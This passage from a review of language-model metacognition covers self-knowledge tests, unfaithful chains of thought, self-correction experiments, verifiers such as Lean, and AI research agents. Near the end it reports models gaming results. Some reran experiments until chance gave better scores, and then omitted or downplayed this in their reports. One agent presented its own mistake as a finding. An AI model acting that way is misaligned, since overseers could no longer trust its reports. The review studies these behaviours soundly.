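| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

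The models' answers reflected some understanding of how AI assistants behave, but no detectable insight into their own peculiarities. The leading models did no better than smaller ones. Asking about "you" instead of agents in general mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering estimates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points. There were peculiarities to detect, since in some of the tests most of the measurable variation in behaviour was specific to the model.

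### Chains of thought that omit the reason

A model that checks its answer by rereading its chain of thought can find only the problems that are visible in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two tests of whether chains of thought mention what influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the first option was the right answer to every example question. Models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but generally gave other reasons for their choice. Chen and colleagues planted hints in the prompt. Models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

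If a chain of thought proves its answer, as a correct record of shuffles does, it does not matter that a hint first suggested the answer. Hints are more dangerous when the steps fall short of a proof. Suppose a hint leads a model to diagnose pneumonia, and the model then lists three symptoms that fit and leaves out one that does not. Every sentence is true, so a line-by-line check finds no errors, and the diagnosis looks more reliable than it is.

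The edited chains in Yoon and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Once the dead ends and second thoughts are gone, what remains is a tidy case for the answer, much like a rationalisation. The model was just as accurate after reading it, but its calibration error was four times as high and its discrimination was worse. (Another model did the editing, so unnatural text may have contributed.)

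A later pass can use the prompt as well as the chain, so it could detect the hint. But the model would have to answer the question again without the hint to determine whether the hint had changed its answer.

Explanations can be informative even when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour, and that they help more than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The paper takes this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, although similarity between a model and its own explanations could also contribute. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two small models trained to predict their own responses to altered prompts. Each model predicted its own responses no better than the other model did after training on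 the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, lists results for and against privileged self-knowledge.

### Metacognitive closure

In *Metacognitive Closure and Consciousness in Large Language Models*, Yoshizawa and Mogi (2026) propose a limit they call metacognitive closure, the difficulty or impossibility of objectively assessing one's own metacognitive state at a particular moment. The idea is a variation on the philosopher Colin McGinn's cognitive closure, the view that evolution may have left human minds unable to understand consciousness. Yoshizawa and Mogi suggest that people differ in their access to their own conscious experience, and that this is one reason researchers cannot agree on whether language models are conscious.

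Yoshizawa and Mogi's proposal about closure mainly concerns people and comes with no theorem or experiment, so it is not a computational limit on transformers. Closure can also change with learning or meditation, whereas a limit on what a network can compute holds for every setting of its weights. Yoshizawa and Mogi count the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves, as an example of closure. A confidently wrong model would fit the same description, but calling this closure would not explain the error.

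### Architecture or training

When a model misjudges its answers, its output doesn't show whether the network is too shallow to do better or training failed to find the right weights.

Several of these results suggest that training is at least partly responsible. R1-Distill-Qwen and the ordinary Qwen model have the same architecture, so the difference in their confidence comes from their training and the chains of thought they learned to write. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4o's predictions about itself without making the network deeper. The medical models computed informative probabilities but stated uninformative ones, which looks like a failure to report a signal they already had.

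But even that failure may have an architectural cause, because the next pass receives the chosen token without its probability. To report the probability, the model has to reconstruct it from earlier activations. The test by Song, Mahowald and Hu is even harder, because the probability of a sentence depends on the probabilities of all its tokens. A poor report could therefore result from the restricted flow of information between passes, poor training or both.

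Success is just as ambiguous, because a model may be relying on unmeasured surface cues. Success also does not contradict the theorems, because nobody has shown that these trivia and medical questions need more sequential steps than one forward pass provides.

A more informative experiment would vary depth and training separately. Researchers could train small transformers with different numbers of layers to state their confidence in their answers to random lists of five-card shuffles, all of the same length. If further training made the models' confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, the earlier failure was due to the weights. If further training did not help but adding layers or writing out intermediate steps did, insufficient depth would be the more likely cause.

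## Trials of self-correction and systems in use

A model that can recognise its mistakes should do better if it can revise its answers. Since about 2023, researchers have tested this by having models review their own answers, and some systems now revise their work many times before anyone sees it. Whether revision helps depends largely on where the information about the mistake comes from.

### Answer, critique, revise

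Most self-correction methods share a loop, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides into three stages. First, a model answers a question. Then the same model, another model or an ordinary program produces feedback on the answer. Finally, the original model reads the question, its old answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback is monitoring and the revision is control.

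Two early methods, both from 2023, used different kinds of feedback. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 criticised and rewrote its own answers to problems in mathematics, coding and dialogue. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model wrote reflections on its failed attempts and kept them for the next try. The feedback on failures came from running the code in programming tasks and from the game itself in game-playing tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, the experimenters used the correct answers to tell the model when it was wrong.

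Both methods raised scores, but only Self-Refine tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without any outside feedback.

### What happened without the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without the correct answers. The models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. One of the tests was CommonSenseQA, which uses multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

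| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the experimenters stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing would raise scores considerably under this rule. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so trying up to two of the remaining four at random would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, a higher score than GPT-4 reached by reviewing its own answers.

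When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers once without the answer key, its score on CommonSenseQA fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo, and none raised its accuracy on either test. Some of the losses were tiny, such as a fall from 91.5% to 91.0%, which is one question out of 200. But Llama 2's fall on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 36.5%, is far too large to be chance.

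Fixed depth probably did not cause these failures. The models wrote out their reviews, so they ran a forward pass for every token, and grade-school problems need few steps. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right.

### Unfair comparisons

Huang and colleagues also found problems in studies that did not use the answer key, including work on multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. A debate that used nine responses per question scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common answer from nine independent attempts, without any criticism, scored 88.2%.

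Another problem was a weak initial prompt. Self-Refine reported an improvement from 44% to 67% on a task of writing text that includes a given list of concepts, but its feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and Self-Refine's revisions lowered this to 75.1%.

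Kamoi and colleagues turn this complaint into a rule that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the information available to the reviser. A system that searches the web only while revising breaks the rule, because it could have searched before answering. Among studies published up to May 2024, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables models to correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions with several answers that a model can check one at a time.

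Reliable outside feedback did help models correct their answers. The CRITIC method let them revise using a code interpreter and web search. Its developers also tested it without these tools, and Kamoi and colleagues list that version as failing to self-correct on both arithmetic and factual questions.

### Answers fixed and answers broken

Revision raises accuracy only if it fixes more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The accuracy after revision is

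p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a reviser fixes 25% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones.

| Right at first, out of 100 | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 4 | 51 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 64 |
| 80 | 5 | 8 | 77 |

The same reviser helps a weak model and harms a strong one, because a strong model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose. The break-even initial accuracy is f/(f + b), or about 71% here. At an initial accuracy of 95%, a reviser that fixed half of all wrong answers would lower accuracy if it broke more than about one in 38 right answers.

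The fix rate f depends on how often a model notices its errors and how often it then finds the right answer. If both rates are 50%, f is 25%. A trial that reports only final accuracy therefore can't show whether a model failed to notice its mistakes or failed to repair them.

### Training models to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model on its own first and second attempts and rewards correct answers. On the competition problems in MATH, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, without outside feedback during the test.

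Training with SCoRe raised the share of wrong answers that the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%. It also cut the rate at which the model turned right answers into wrong ones from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for most of the improvement. This second change doesn't require self-knowledge, because a model that always repeated its first answer would never spoil a right one. That model would also fix nothing, so the higher fix rate shows that training made the revisions somewhat better targeted.

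How well a model learned to correct itself depended on whose mistakes it trained on. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on ready-made pairs of wrong and right answers. It became nearly as good as SCoRe at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it got worse at correcting its own. After training on one set of programming problems, SCoRe also improved its answers on another, HumanEval, where its second attempts were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than its first.

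SCoRe needed an answer key during training, so its self-correction is intrinsic only in the sense that the model no longer needs the key when someone uses it.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 go further and backtrack without being prompted. Their developers reward correct final answers and let the models write at length before answering, so they can abandon a bad approach. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in collections of training text. The typical example contained none in five collections for ordinary chat models, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Ye and colleagues had already found that small transformers learned to correct themselves from worked solutions with inserted mistakes, and much of what reasoning models write is now the same kind of material.

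### The same error in the model's text and in a user's

Tsui tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. The experiment put an error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. The wording was identical in both cases. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

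A model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's text and 28% of errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, on tests that ranged from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Neither missing knowledge nor insufficient depth can explain the gap between the two conditions, since both use the same error and the same network. But the conditions differ in more than who made the mistake, because the model has to reply to a user's message, whereas it will most likely stop after its own sentence "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

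Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from about 5% of the errors in its own text, which rose to 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89%. "Wait" stops the model from ending its reply at that point, and each further token adds another pass through the network, though the word itself gives the model no information about the error.

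Some of the effect does not depend on new text. For two small models, Tsui calculated the average difference between their activations in the two conditions at the last token of the error. Subtracting this difference at one layer made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random change of the same size generally did little. The models therefore already had a signal that could trigger correction, but did not use it when the error was in their own reply. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the same direction, so it must work in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the methods that improve self-correction do not explain why writing a token should make its error harder to detect.

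The 64.5% figure does not estimate how many everyday mistakes models could catch, because most of the inserted errors were ones the model would not have made. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest as errors, wherever they appeared.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. On grade-school problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 92% of errors in its own text and 89% of errors in a user's. Fine-tuning an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning cut its blind spot by 76%. The tests were largely mathematical, but over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a habit of rechecking rather than new facts.

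### Where a second look helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on several kinds of task. These included satisfiability problems, in which a model had to find values that make a logical formula true; BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems; and HLE, a set of expert-level questions. The table shows how many wrong answers the models fixed and how many right answers they broke per 100 questions.

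| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 fixed, 2.1 broken | 12.7, 4.1 | 8.5, 9.8 | 9.0, 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9, 0 | 9.9, 6.8 | 12.8, 13.3 | 11.0, 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5, 0.4 | 14.1, 2.4 | 7.0, 3.3 | 15.0, 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6, 0.4 | 14.8, 9.6 | 15.5, 9.8 | 15.5, 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (two versions) | 3.0, 0 | 1.8, 0.4 | 4.0, 2.9 | 10.6, 9.3 |

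Accuracy rose in 18 of these 20 cases, a very different result from 2023, but the reasons differ by column. On satisfiability, the models changed many wrong answers and almost no right ones, which is what good monitoring would produce. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11 questions in 100 right, then changed 8.5 of those to wrong answers and corrected 11 others. Its accuracy rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that ignored its first answer and drew a new one, with a 12% chance of being right each time, would have produced a similar pattern.

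Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task are to verify. This rating correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65), and a rating of how much reasoning each task requires correlated less strongly (0.54). On tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, revision helped little or made the answers worse.

The word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no simple test of a good clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Such cases fit Ji and colleagues' argument, in their account of metacognition, that a loop is only resampling or rewriting unless each round changes the system's estimate of what still needs doing.

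Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with taking the most common of several fresh answers, so their gains are open to the objection that Huang and colleagues raised about debate. The objection is weaker for satisfiability, where revision lost almost no right answers.

### The gap between generating and verifying

The generation–verification gap is how much better a system is at judging answers than at producing them. One way to measure it is to have a model write several answers to each question and keep the one it rates highest. If single answers are right 60% of the time and the chosen ones 75%, the model's judgment has added 15 percentage points. This gain depends on discrimination, the model's ability to rate right answers above wrong ones, and not on calibration.

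Checking a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem is much easier than finding one, because it only requires substituting the values. Checking a date is almost as hard as recalling it. Someone who does not know when a treaty was signed gains little from looking at a proposed year, although a second fact, such as who was king at the time, might rule it out. For a single pass, checking the result of a long list of shuffles is usefully easier than computing it only when the pass has access to the written steps.

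The gap therefore depends on the form of the answer as well as on the subject. A model asked only whether a program is correct has to work through the program, but if it is given a failing input, it only has to trace one run. Kamoi and colleagues attribute much of the interest in self-correction to the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, which is true for only some tasks.

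### Tests, proof checkers and other outside judges

An outside checker can be far more reliable than the model that uses it. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can miss faults that appear only on other inputs. Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, includes a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. This checker runs for as many steps as the proof requires, so the limits on a fixed-depth network do not apply to it.

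A checker's reliability matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer has only a 9% chance of being right. If half of the attempts were right, 99% of the answers the same checker accepted would be correct. If the checker never passed a wrong answer, the model could keep trying until an answer passed, and 5,000 attempts would give it a 99% chance of success.

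Lean comes close to that ideal, but it checks only what someone has stated formally. Lance Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses a well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One step assumes that nᵏ·2⁻ⁿ is less than 1, which is false for small n. Mathematicians ignore this exception on paper, but Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. It also requires a laborious proof that a few obviously fast operations are fast. Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the formal statement differs from the intended one.

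Training can move some of this checking into the model. Gai and colleagues trained small transformers to write strings of nested brackets, then added an outside verifier that could make a model retract its last choice. A model of the same size trained on transcripts of this process did not perform as well as the original model with its verifier, but larger models did. They then tried a simpler rule, in which the verifier flagged a bad token and the program deleted a fixed number of tokens. A model of the original size learned to write its own signals to go back and did as well without the verifier, at least on strings like those in its training. Whether a model can take over a verifier's work therefore depends partly on how complicated that work is.

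### Mathematics in late 2026

AI systems have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). They include a faster way of multiplying matrices and a proof of the unique games conjecture, which is central to the study of how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Both results came with Lean proofs. Aaronson now presumes that any proof from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise, because the companies have repeatedly backed up their announcements with Lean.

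A system could hardly produce such proofs without detecting bad steps and replacing them. If a proof had 200 steps and each had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right about once in 28,000 attempts. The bad steps could have been detected by the model rereading its work, a second model, Lean or a person.

The October release included a proof that randomness does not let programs with very little memory solve more problems. It came without a Lean version, but OpenAI had posted one by 15 October. The argument was good enough to publish before outsiders could check it by machine, which suggests that it had been checked capably in ordinary mathematical language. The published record does not show how much of that checking the model did alone.

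The system solved 372 problems, fewer than 10% of those OpenAI gave it, which implies that it tried more than 3,700. This success rate measures problem-solving, not how well the system monitors its own work. The same 372 solutions could come from a system with excellent self-knowledge, which reported that it had failed on all the other problems, or from one with very little, which announced 3,700 proofs and left Lean to reject nine in ten. Fortnow does not report how many wrong proofs the system judged correct.

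### Research and office work

Results are worse in work without a proof checker. The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own tasks, such as planning studies and designing charts, and graded them by the standard it would apply to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met that standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clear failure of monitoring in an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its own results contained the evidence of the mistake, but to notice it, GPT-6 Astra had to check why the answers were missing, and no error message prompted it to do so.

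Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe the opposite case, in which the monitoring worked but the models did not use it to correct their claims. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better training method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show both recognised that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing and Sol's left them out, so people had to check each result.

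Feedback from the world can still help a model that judges itself poorly. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Reflexion used games in a similar way in 2023. The game shows how well the player did, but the player has to work out which decisions hurt the result.

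These systems divide monitoring in different ways. Lean locates an error when it rejects a proof at a particular line, so the model only has to repair it. If a model abandons an idea before writing any formal proof, it has relied on its own assessment or another model's. To measure how much of the monitoring the model does, researchers could have it record a verdict on every attempt before the checker runs, then compare its verdicts with the checker's on problems of similar difficulty.
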